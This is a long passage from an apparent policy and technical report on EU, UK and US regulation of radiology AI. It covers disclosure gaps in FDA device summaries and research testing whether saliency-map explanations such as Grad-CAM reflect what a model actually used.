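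Even if Article 86 applied, it would do little to help anyone catch an error in time. Suppose the software failed to flag a scan with a bleed, and no radiologist opened it for three hours. The hospital could explain that the software had left the scan in its normal place in the queue and that a radiologist then read it. That explanation might help the patient complain or sue, but it would come after the harm and would not show why the network missed the bleed.

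### When the duties apply

The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley explains that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to show compliance. The proposal became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

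| Duty | Who must comply | When it applies to imaging AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Mainly manufacturers | Since May 2021, with extra time for some older products |
| Support for staff AI literacy (Article 4) | Manufacturers and hospitals | Since February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| Interpretable outputs and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | Manufacturers | From 2 August 2028 |
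| Competent human overseers (Article 26) | Hospitals | From 2 August 2028 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Hospitals | Not for products that are high-risk only through device law |

The literacy duty is the only part of the Act already in force that directly concerns how radiologists use these products. It originally required manufacturers and hospitals to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to support AI literacy, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could probably comply with a short course on what its software does and where it tends to fail.

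A manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the new date of 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it makes no significant change to the design. For example, a brain-bleed detector that reached its first European hospital in July 2028 could still be on sale, unchanged, in 2032. The exemption could also lead a manufacturer to postpone an improvement that would make the full duties apply.

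Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of their age. Public bodies run many of Europe's hospitals, and this deadline would apply to systems intended for those hospitals if regulators and courts treat them as public authorities.

Standards could still make the vague wording of Articles 13 and 14 more specific, because the law presumes that a product meeting an official harmonised standard complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The standards on transparency and human oversight are still in development, so a manufacturer designing a product for 2028 does not yet know what evidence of interpretability will be enough.

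### The attempt to move devices out of the Act

In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) made a second proposal, which could matter more than the delay. It would revise the MDR and also change Annex I of the AI Act, which lists product laws in two sections. Products under Section A must meet the high-risk duties directly. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under Section B, and Articles 13 and 14 are not among them. Those products face similar requirements only if legislators or the Commission write them into the product law.

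Manufacturers wanted medical devices in Section B. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* says that complying with both the AI Act and the MDR would add complexity and delay. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the industry's trade association MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that looks for cancer in tissue samples. The MDR already requires its maker to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety after sale, and the association argues that a separate assessment of the AI would add no meaningful check. This argument is persuasive for accuracy testing, which both laws cover, but weaker for automation bias, which the MDR does not mention.

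*Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by Health Action International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, opposed the move. It warned that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful obligations attached to it, and that copying the Act's requirements into device law would not close the gap.

The European Parliament sided with the manufacturers during the Omnibus negotiations. Its March 2026 amendments would have moved the product laws in Section A to Section B, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, a summary for device companies. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep both sets of requirements, and MedTech Europe reports that the Council's position prevailed. In the final law, only machinery moved to Section B, while medical devices stayed in Section A. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk AI excessive, called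 the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

Under the Omnibus, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit the matching parts of the AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14. According to the recitals, the Act complements product law by addressing risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency. If the Commission follows that reasoning, it will find it hard to treat general device rules on instructions and usability as equivalent to a duty to make outputs interpretable.

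The proposal to revise the MDR is still under consideration, however. It would give device law precedence and in effect move the AI Act's requirements into an annex of the MDR, according to a specialist at the testing company TÜV SÜD quoted by RAPS. The Parliament's public health committee has since adopted a position that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council settled its negotiating position on 8 December 2026. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, criticised the Council's position in *Medizinprodukte* for reducing independent checks and safety requirements for AI. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is relevant here because a product that no longer needs an outside assessment is no longer high-risk under Article 6(1).

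Parliament and Council still have to agree on a text, so Articles 13 and 14 may never apply directly to imaging AI, even though they are already law.

### What device law already requires

Under the MDR, a manufacturer must evaluate its product clinically, manage its risks, including user error, and monitor its performance after sale. The instructions must state the product's intended purpose, its intended patients and users, its performance, and any limitations and warnings. These requirements do not oblige the software to give reasons for a result. But the MDR has no equivalent of the US definition that stops triage software from marking an image, so triage software sold in Europe could outline a suspected bleed without becoming a different type of device.

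The public sees much less than the notified body does. Article 32 requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. The summary must describe the intended patients, the clinical evidence, the remaining risks and the training users need, and a notified body must validate it. Official guidance on software gives image analysis for treatment decisions in acute stroke as an example of class III, so such a product would need a summary, but a class IIa nodule detector or a class IIb program would not. In the US, even an ordinary 510(k) clearance produces a public document.

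*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro, Malpani and colleagues, 2024) examined what manufacturers publish when the law does not require a summary. It covered the 14 class IIb radiology AI products the researchers could find with a CE mark, which shows that a manufacturer has declared its product compliant with EU law. The researchers searched company websites, scientific papers and the EU's device database for answers to 55 questions about development, testing, ethics and limits on use. Each answer earned one point if fully available, half a point if partly available and nothing if missing.

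The median product scored 29.1%, or 16 points out of 55, and scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. Warnings about particular groups of patients or clinical settings were scarce. Information about training data was often missing, so a hospital often could not have told from public information whether a product was trained on patients like its own.

The scores measure public disclosure against the researchers' own questionnaire. A product could score badly even if its manual, which the hospital receives on purchase, contained much of the missing information. The study did not test whether better-documented products were safer or whether their users caught more errors. It does show that voluntary publication had not made up for the lack of a legal duty to publish this information.

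A later review found more published research, though it measured something different. Antonissen, Tryfonos, Houben and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, counted peer-reviewed papers on 173 CE-marked products available in 2023. Two-thirds of the products had at least one paper, compared with 36% of the 100 products in a 2020 survey. Most papers still dealt with technical performance or diagnostic accuracy. Only 31% of products had published evidence about the effects of using them, such as changes in clinicians' decisions or patients' health, up from 18%.

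### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Great Britain regulates imaging AI under device regulations from 2002, which derive from older EU law, and also accepts products with a CE mark. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), is one of the three agencies that issued the non-binding transparency principles of 2024. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, and the proposed changes to the MDR would apply there, according to a UK government memorandum.

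The MHRA has approached explainability partly through the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator work through regulatory problems using real products. Its pilot began in 2024 and included a Philips tool that drafts the closing summary of a radiology report. A doctor can check that draft against the findings above it, whereas a network that classifies a scan has no written source to check its output against. A pilot with only a few products can help the regulator decide what evidence to request about an explanation, but it is unlikely to show whether explanations help readers catch errors.

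In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a national commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare, led by the ophthalmologist Alastair Denniston, and asked it to recommend a new framework during 2026. Its recommendations are advisory and bind manufacturers only if the MHRA or the government turns them into rules. Separately, the government has published draft device regulations that the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) calls the most significant overhaul of Great Britain's pre-market rules in years.

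### Interpretability without a test

The European approach has advantages. It treats oversight as depending on the software, the user and the hospital together, whereas the US labelling rules mostly concern whether the manufacturer has supplied the right information. It explicitly mentions automation bias, which accuracy figures in a manual do little to prevent. It also doesn't prescribe a technique. A 2024 law requiring saliency maps would have committed manufacturers to that method whether or not it worked.

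The drawback of that flexibility is that the Act requires interpretable outputs but sets no test for them. A manufacturer might show only that radiologists understood its overlay, without testing whether the overlay reflected how the model reached its output or helped them reject wrong outputs. The product could then appear to comply with Article 13 even if it made oversight worse.

Article 9 of the Act requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems against metrics defined in advance. Manufacturers choose these metrics and don't have to include the error detection rate, though a notified body could object to metrics that ignored the user. US rules, unlike the Act, require evidence that detection software improves reader performance, but they don't require interpretable outputs. Neither system requires manufacturers to report the error detection rate.

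The unfinished standards are the most practical place to fix this. A standard on human oversight could require manufacturers to test readers, with and without the explanation, on cases that include known software errors. Manufacturers would report the share of errors readers caught and the number of correct outputs they overturned. Notified bodies would then have a result to assess, and a manufacturer whose explanation did not help would find out before hospitals relied on it.

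## What published device summaries disclose

Manufacturers of imaging AI may offer explanations even where no rule requires them, and the device summary is the easiest public place to look for them. Companies write these summaries, and FDA publishes them for most of the devices it authorises. For a 510(k) clearance, the regulations require the summary to give enough detail for a reader to understand why FDA found the device substantially equivalent to its predicate. A company can meet this requirement mostly by comparing the two products, while saying little about how its model works or what data it was trained on.

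### How to audit a summary

An auditor first has to choose the devices. FDA gives each one a product code, so searching for QAS and QFM will collect the radiology triage software. Kavishwar and Lotter (2026), in *FDA AI Search*, point out that FDA's databases hold only limited information about each device and that the summaries are non-searchable PDFs. They used a language model to extract features from the summaries and built a search website from the results. An auditor could do the same, but would need to check a sample by hand.

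The codes that researchers search affect which AI products they count. Researchers who built a database of image-reading products searched ten codes and found 104 AI products cleared between January 2016 and October 2023, 59% of them triage software. For *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) searched six of those ten codes from May 2018 to October 2023 and found 98 devices, 68% of them triage software. Neither count covers most of the AI in radiology, because both teams left out general software for managing and processing images, which accounted for 200 of the 298 radiology devices on the list that Youssef and colleagues used.

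The auditor also has to decide whether to count products or clearances. The 104 products in the database had 140 clearances between them, because a company often needs a new clearance for a new version. Counting clearances gives extra weight to companies that update often.

The next step is to list the items to look for, which should be specific. If the item is "describes the training data", readers will disagree about whether the phrase "images of the pathology" is enough. "States the number of training scans" leaves less room to disagree. Two people should extract the items separately and compare results, as was done for the 104-product database.

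Finally, the auditor needs to record each item as reported, stated as not done, or not mentioned. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) recorded clinical performance studies this way for 903 devices listed up to August 2024. Companies reported a study for 505 devices (55.9%) and stated that there had been none for 218 (24.1%). For the other 180 (19.9%), the public documents contained no information either way.

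This distinction is easy to lose when such figures are repeated. A 2026 article, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, cites a review of 903 devices for the claim that 44% "had studies that were not reported publicly". That number matches the sum of the 24.1% with no study and the 19.9% with no information. If the article added those two figures, it counted devices with no known study as having unreported studies.

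### Few products explain their outputs

The database of 104 products is the most detailed count of explanations in imaging AI. Its compilers looked at what each product shows the user beyond its main prediction. They defined explanation broadly, counting boxes, heatmaps, descriptions in words (such as calling a lesion "round"), measurements (such as a width of 2 cm) and similar images from the training data. They also looked for counterfactual explanations, in which software alters the image just enough to reverse its own prediction, for example to show how a nodule would have to look for the model to classify it as harmless.

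| Type of explanation | Products offering it |
|---|---|
| None | The largest group |
| Location, such as a box or heatmap | The most common type of explanation |
| Description in words | 5 |
| Measurement | 5 |
| Similar example from the training data | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 0 |

"None" was most common mainly because most of the products were triage software, which is not allowed to mark the image. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage software, so a hospital could not have bought one from this list to outline a suspected bleed, even if manufacturers were able to build it. The 14 products for breast cancer included triage, detection, diagnosis and combined software.

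Many of the boxes are simply the output of detection software. At most 11 of the 104 products offered any explanation other than boxes and heatmaps, and fewer did if some products appear in two rows of the table. Even a measurement may not explain a suspicion score, since software can report that a nodule is 2 cm wide when the score depended on something else.

The database stops in October 2023, but most entries on FDA's list date from 2023 or later, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) provide a newer count in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, though it covers all medical specialties and uses a different method. They searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for words connected with six principles of trustworthy AI, then read the passages they found. Only 18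 devices disclosed a method of explanation, usually a generic visualisation, a saliency map or a highlighted region. Just five summaries used the word "explainability".

Salih and colleagues give the share as 3.5% of the 519 summaries they kept for analysis. They had dropped the other 586 for containing no relevant evidence, so the share of all the summaries they screened is 1.6%. They also found that about a quarter of the 519 had no evidence for any of the six principles. Including the 586 raises that to almost two-thirds.

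The two counts used different criteria, so these figures do not mean that explanations became rarer after 2023. The earlier researchers read each summary to find out what the product displays and counted every box. Salih and colleagues looked for text that presents something as evidence of explainability, and a company that sells a nodule detector may see no reason to describe its boxes that way. In both counts, products that offer reasons for their outputs are uncommon.

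### Missing details about how companies built their models

Summaries also disclose little about the device as a whole. Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,016 devices in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*. They date the count to May 2025 in one place and December 2024 in another. They found algorithmic details "beyond generic terms" for 55.8% of devices, only basic AI terms for 28.6%, and no detail about AI for 15.6%.

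The 55.8% figure makes disclosure look better than it is, because it includes any company that merely mentioned machine learning, deep learning or convolutional neural networks, a type of network widely used on images. A radiologist who learns that a product uses deep learning still doesn't know when it is likely to fail, and most competing products use roughly the same methods.

Details about the data would be more useful. Youssef and colleagues checked whether companies published the instructions they gave to the people who labelled the training images, and whether they gave access to the training data. Labelling instructions matter because the model learns an inconsistent rule if one labeller marks every faint shadow as a possible nodule and another marks only clear cases. None of the 98 devices had published instructions in its summary, on its web page or in a linked paper, and only one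 company gave access to its training data.

The other detail was the ground truth, the answer a company treats as correct when it tests the software. The summaries gave no definition for 56 devices and, for another 27, referred to experts without giving their qualifications. Companies cited a biopsy for seven devices, an established clinical standard for five and a measurement from another medical device for three. Hospitals need this information to interpret an accuracy figure, because 90% agreement with biopsies shows that software can detect cancer, while software that agrees as often with one radiologist may have copied that radiologist's mistakes.

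Looking up a device's predicate often does not fill these gaps. Youssef and colleagues traced the devices back through their predicates and often arrived at products for a different disease. Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms, reached the market by comparison with OsteoDetect, which looks for broken bones, so reading about OsteoDetect will not help a hospital judge Transpara. EchoGo Pro, for coronary artery disease, claimed equivalence to a product for breast lesions. FDA allows such comparisons because it groups these products by the kind of task they perform, and the special controls still require performance tests for each new device.

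### Plans for future changes

A growing number of summaries also cover updates that a manufacturer intends to make. In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the company and FDA agree in advance which changes the company may make without a new clearance, and how it will test them. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that most makers of AI devices do not use these plans. The plans still matter for oversight because an update can change the errors a radiologist has learned to expect.

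*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026) scored the public documents for all 34 radiology AI devices with such plans. Two reviewers gave each device up to eight points, with two each for describing the plan specifically, for data and validation, for testing in realistic settings, and for monitoring and updates after sale. Anything the summary left out scored zero. Scores averaged five and ranged from zero to eight. The reviewers' totals differed by only 0.29 points on average, so the low scores were not the result of one reviewer being harsher than the other.

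Twenty-six of the 34 devices received full marks for describing the plan, but devices lost points on what happens afterwards. Caption Health's software for measuring ejection fraction, which led FDA to create a new device class, scored six out of eight because its summary covered everything except monitoring and updates. Continuous monitoring was rare in public summaries. The reviewers concluded that it was absent, but they gave three devices credit for it. Only one device, the mammography product MammoScreen BD, received all eight points.

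The reviewers also found no trigger for retraining, such as a fall in sensitivity below a set level, in the public documents. A radiology department could learn that a company may retrain its model on new scans, but not how much worse the software would have to get first.

For nine of the 34 devices, FDA's database and the device summary disagreed about whether a plan existed, and the reviewers had to read the documents to find out. An auditor who relied on the database alone would have missed about a quarter of the plans.

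### A 2026 summary, item by item

On 27 January 2026, FDA cleared a new version of Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage for brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. The previous version looked for aneurysms larger than 5 mm on CT angiograms of the head, scans designed to show the arteries. The new one looks for aneurysms of 3 mm or more on any contrast-enhanced CT that includes the brain. Aidoc's summary is nine pages long.

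The table compares Aidoc's public summary with items from FDA's January 2025 draft guidance. In the draft, FDA asks for most of these items in the application, which the public does not see, and companies can leave trade secrets out of the summary. A gap in the last column therefore means that a hospital cannot learn that item from the public document, though Aidoc may still have given it to FDA.

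| Item | What Aidoc disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Takes contrast CT scans; produces a notification and an unmarked preview | Little |
| Model | A deep-learning algorithm | Its architecture |
| Training data | "images of the pathology" | Number of scans, their sources and the patients |
| Labelling | People tagged critical findings by hand | Who they were and what instructions they had |
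| Independence of test data | Test cases "distinct in time or center" from training cases | How many came from hospitals that also supplied training data |
| Test sites | Six in the US | Their locations and types |
| Reference standard | Three senior board-certified radiologists | How often they disagreed, and how they settled it |
| Patients | Age and sex | Race, ethnicity and the sizes of the aneurysms |
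| Equipment | Scanner makers, slice thickness and type of scan | Little |
| Overall accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals | How common Aidoc assumed aneurysms to be |
| Accuracy by subgroup | Nothing | Results by age, sex, scanner, type of scan and aneurysm size |

Some of this disclosure is good. Under the draft, at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and Aidoc used six, though it does not say where they are. A hospital can also check whether the test included its own make of scanner. The wording on independence is weaker than it first appears, because the word "or" means that some of Aidoc's test cases could have come from the same hospitals as the training data, at a later date. The draft advises that test data should generally come from different sites.

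The most serious gap is the lack of separate results for what changed in the new version. Of the 544 test scans, 274 were ordinary contrast scans and 270 were angiograms, but Aidoc reports a single sensitivity of 87.8% for all of them. If the aneurysms were evenly split between the two scan types, a sensitivity of 95% on angiograms and only 80% on ordinary scans would produce about the same combined figure. Aidoc also gives no separate result for aneurysms between 3 and 5 mm. A hospital that bought the new version to find small aneurysms on ordinary scans could not tell from the summary how well it does so.

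The test set contained 246 scans with an aneurysm and 298 without. The overall sensitivity of 87.8% means that the software flagged 216 of the 246 scans with an aneurysm and missed 30. The overall specificity of 91.6% means that it correctly did not flag 273 of the 298 scans without one and wrongly flagged 25. Of its 241 alerts in the test, 216 (90%) were correct.

Yet Aidoc reports a positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, of only 47.6%. Aneurysms are much less common in practice than in the test set, so Aidoc must have adjusted the figure for a lower prevalence that it does not state. The formula makes it possible to work out what that was:

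positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

The reported value fits a prevalence of about 8%. In 1,000 scans, 80 would show an aneurysm, and the software would flag 70 of them. It would also flag 77 of the 920 scans without one, so slightly more than half of its alerts would be wrong. At a hospital where only 3% of scans showed an aneurysm, about three-quarters would be wrong, and radiologists would have good reason to distrust them. The hospital could have predicted this error rate before buying if the summary had stated the assumed prevalence.

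The summary also contains mistakes. Aidoc's conclusion says the software is intended for "incidental pulmonary embolism", a blood clot in the lungs, which suggests that someone copied the text from another product's summary. The text refers to four additional alarm thresholds, but the results table has three. Aidoc also says its timing figures cover only correct alerts, but it gives their number as 241, which is the total of correct and false alerts. These errors don't show that the software is unsafe, but FDA published the summary with them in it.

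Despite its gaps, this summary would count towards the 55.8% with specific algorithmic detail in the audit by Loganathan and colleagues, because it contains the words "deep learning".

### Thin disclosure does not prove thin review

In September 2025, Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute published an objection to audits of this kind. According to Carey's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*, they distinguish rigour, which is how well a company tested its device, from transparency, which is how much of that testing the public can see. A preprint, *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, draws the same distinction and warns that what looks like weak testing may sometimes be weak reporting.

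Diab and Lotter base their account on FDA's guidance and their own experience developing cleared devices. In their experience, FDA expects test data from several clinical sites not used in training, with patients who resemble those the device is for. Its guidance on software that takes measurements implies that tests on artificial images may sometimes be enough. Diab and Lotter still suspect that nearly all companies with AI products of this type tested them on clinical data, even where the summary does not mention it. Lotter adds that companies tend to disclose less when they modify a device and seek another clearance.

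The audits contain evidence for this objection. A company cannot calculate sensitivity without deciding which scans truly show the disease, so any company that reported a sensitivity must have had a ground truth, even if it never defined it publicly. Companies that published no labelling instructions probably had those too, since people who label thousands of scans presumably receive some guidance. The special controls also require manufacturers to give FDA a detailed description of the algorithm. In its draft, FDA goes further and asks for enough detail in the application to let a competent AI practitioner build an equivalent model, which no company would put in a public summary.

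The BriefCase clearance also suggests that FDA saw more than the public did. According to FDA's database, the application arrived on 17 April 2025, and the review took just over nine months. FDA's clearance letter refers to a submission dated 22 December 2025, probably because Aidoc sent further material during the review. The published summary still gives its preparation date as 24 January 2025 and doesn't show what FDA asked for or what Aidoc changed in response.

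For these reasons, the audits do not measure how carefully FDA reviews devices. The 56 summaries that omit a ground truth, for example, reveal very little about the tests those companies ran. Researchers who conducted a census of outcome trials accept the same limit, writing that a lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", as quoted in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

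Even if the objection is right, the undisclosed testing may have been poor, and Diab and Lotter only "suspect" that their view of measurement software is correct. The objection also applies less to the 218 devices whose makers stated that they had done no clinical performance study, since nothing is missing from those records. Even those statements depend on wording, because one company may call a test on stored patient scans a clinical study while another calls it laboratory testing.

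More importantly for oversight, a hospital can't act on evidence that only FDA has seen. If FDA knew how BriefCase performed on small aneurysms and found the result acceptable, patients benefited from its review. But a radiologist deciding how much to rely on the absence of an alert would still not know how well the device performed. To improve disclosure, Diab and Lotter recommend a mandatory checklist for reporting performance tests in 510(k) summaries and a database of test results run by a third party. The checklist would also settle many of the arguments about rigour, because companies would have to say when a test was not done, which they can now omit.

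### Has disclosure improved?

The 2024 transparency principles and the January 2025 draft could have improved the summaries by now. The 2021 principles on good machine learning practice, from the same three regulators, could also have improved them.

The summaries improved slightly after the 2021 principles. Researchers scored 1,012 of them on 17 items and found that the average rose by 0.88 points, though the overall average was only 3.3.

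Salih and colleagues found that the share of summaries with evidence on fairness, usually accuracy figures for different groups of patients, rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. Explanations appeared in at most 5.5% of summaries in any year, and in none in 2023. These percentages all exclude the 586 summaries that the researchers dropped at the start.

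Overall, the odds that a summary covered at least three of the six principles rose by an estimated 2% a year, with a confidence interval running from a 12% fall to a 19% rise. These figures show no clear general improvement, but they are a poor test of the 2024 principles or the 2025 draft. Salih and colleagues looked for a steady trend over five years, so they could have missed a jump near the end. They also sorted devices by year of clearance. If a typical review took as long as BriefCase's, most companies with a 2025 clearance would have applied before the draft came out or soon after.

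The comparison is more encouraging for planned-change documents, on which FDA finished its guidance in December 2024. The 12 radiology devices with submission numbers from 2025 averaged 5.75 points out of eight, against about 4.5 for the 22 earlier ones. Part of the difference comes from two 2020 clearances for a single Caption Health product. Without them, the earlier average is 4.9. With so few devices, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance or to a different mix of companies. But it is plausible that final guidance on a document FDA must approve has more effect than draft guidance on summaries in general.

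To show that a guidance document improved disclosure, researchers would need to estimate what companies would have disclosed without it. They could sort summaries by application date and compare successive versions of the same product, to avoid mistaking a change in the kinds of device on the market for a change in openness. They could then use imaging devices without AI as a comparison group, since their makers also report the number of test sites and the ages of patients, but the AI guidance is not meant for them. If reporting of these items improved equally in both groups, the cause was probably something other than the guidance, such as stricter FDA reviewers.

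A sudden increase in 510(k) summaries with model cards that follow the draft's template would be strong evidence of the draft's influence, because companies had little reason to use that format before the draft appeared. FDA could get clearer evidence by asking a randomly chosen half of applicants to complete a disclosure checklist and comparing their summaries with those of the other applicants. It also has its letters asking companies for more information, which outside researchers lack. If a reviewer cited the draft when asking for results by aneurysm size, and those results then appeared in the published summary, the draft's influence would be fairly clear for that device.

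## Whether image explanations show what the model used

Cleared products offer few explanations, and these are mostly boxes and heatmaps. Their value for oversight depends on whether they accurately show what the model used. Researchers have been testing this since 2018, mainly on research models rather than commercial products. Heatmaps have been poor evidence of how a model read a single image. But specialists have exposed serious faults in medical models by combining heatmaps with other tests.

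### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM is probably the most widely used method for making saliency maps. It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded in each part of the image. One filter might respond to bright curved bands and another to the edges of ribs. The network combines these feature maps into a score for each finding, such as a bleed.

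Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, described the calculation:

1. For every cell of a feature map, calculate how much the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Its average over all the cells is the weight of that feature map.
2. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results together, cell by cell.
3. Replace negative totals with zero, then stretch the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

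Suppose a tiny network has two feature maps of four cells each, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2.

| Cell | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The heatmap is brightest at the bottom right. The top right cell has a weighted sum larger in size than the top left cell's, but the sum is negative because the cell counted against the finding, so it looks the same as an area that had no effect on the result. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative sums because those areas probably belong to something else in the picture, such as a dog when the heatmap is meant to locate a cat. In a head CT, a negative area might be the sharp edge of a calcium deposit, which a radiologist checking a false alarm would want to know about.

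The averaging in step 1 can also lose information, because a feature that raises the score in one place and lowers it in another may get a weight near zero. The result is also coarse. The networks Selvaraju and colleagues used had grids of 14 by 14 cells, so on a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would be 2.5 cm wide, wider than many lung nodules.

### The right place and the right reason

People usually judge a heatmap by whether it highlights the diseased area. A heatmap can pass this test without showing what the model used. In the earlier example, the overlay highlighted a bleed even though the network had relied on breathing tubes.

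Researchers still confuse whether a heatmap highlights the right part of an image with whether it shows what the model used. *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* describes a network that classifies lung tissue under the microscope. Its heatmaps concentrated on dense tumour cells, and the researchers took this as evidence that "the model attends to diagnostically relevant structures". That follows only if the heatmap method accurately shows what the model used, which highlighting tumour cells does not prove. *Saliency-Bench*, a newer set of standard tests for such maps, also conflates the two ideas when it describes a good map as one that highlights what influenced the prediction and so aligns the model's rationale with human reasoning. A map cannot do both if the model relied on something a clinician would not, such as a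 tube visible in the image.

To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the model or the image and see whether the map changes as it should.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took a trained network and replaced what it had learned with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. By the end, nothing the network had learned remained, so a faithful map should have looked very different. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, as if diagnoses had been assigned to CT scans at random. These networks could only memorise the answers, so a method that produced the same maps for them as for networks trained on the correct labels could not have been explaining any real link between image and label.

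Grad-CAM's maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network, as did maps of the plain gradients. Guided backpropagation, which makes sharper pictures by discarding negative signals, produced almost the same map however much of the network they scrambled. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by the one from guided backpropagation. The unchanged maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Such a program could draw a neat outline of a lung from the X-ray alone, even though that outline may look like a sensible reason for diagnosing pneumonia.

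Two years earlier, Selvaraju and colleagues had reported that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both gave the same answer. That finding is hard to reconcile with the later failure, and the conflict is a good reason not to choose a method by how helpful people find its images.

A map can pass the randomisation test and still be wrong, because the test only checks that the map changes when the model does. Failing the test may not prove that a method is unreliable either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. The researchers built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so they knew which object a correct map should highlight. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures.

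### Tests on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues applied the randomisation test to radiology and added tests for location and consistency. They trained networks to recognise collapsed lungs and pneumonia using two public collections totalling about 25,000 chest X-rays. None of the eight saliency map methods they tried passed every test.

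To test location, the researchers scored how well each heatmap covered the abnormality without extending beyond it, with 1 as a perfect score. The best method, XRAI, scored 0.22 for collapsed lungs and 0.52 for pneumonia. Networks trained specifically to locate these conditions scored 0.40 and 0.60. The researchers also tested a single fixed mask, made by averaging the marked areas from earlier X-rays. The mask did not depend on the patient's own image, yet it did at least as well as every method except XRAI. A heatmap can therefore appear to locate pneumonia simply because pneumonia tends to occur in the same parts of the chest.

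XRAI failed the randomisation test on both collections because its maps changed too little when the network lost everything it had learned. Grad-CAM passed on both but located disease no better than the fixed mask. A company that chose its method by how well the maps matched the disease would have picked one that failed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation passed in this study after failing in 2018, which supports the criticism that the result depends on the data and on where researchers set the pass mark.

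Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice and compared the two heatmaps for each X-ray. For collapsed lungs, the similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 depending on the heatmap method, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.98 for two networks trained to outline the collapse. As with the dementia networks described earlier, the differences do not prove that the heatmaps were unfaithful. But if a manufacturer retrained its model, a hospital might see quite different heatmaps and be unable to tell whether the model's behaviour had changed. Arun and colleagues recommend using networks trained to locate disease when location is the aim, as detection software already does.

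*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten types of finding as a reference, and a separate group outlined them again to show how closely people agree. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's, and its hottest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the point a radiologist chose.

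Results varied widely around these averages. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists', while for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1% better. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. The network was very good at recognising support devices such as tubes, yet the heatmap's hottest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues note that poor location could come from either the network or the heatmap method. The network might have relied on other signs of severe illness, since very ill patients tend to have tubes.

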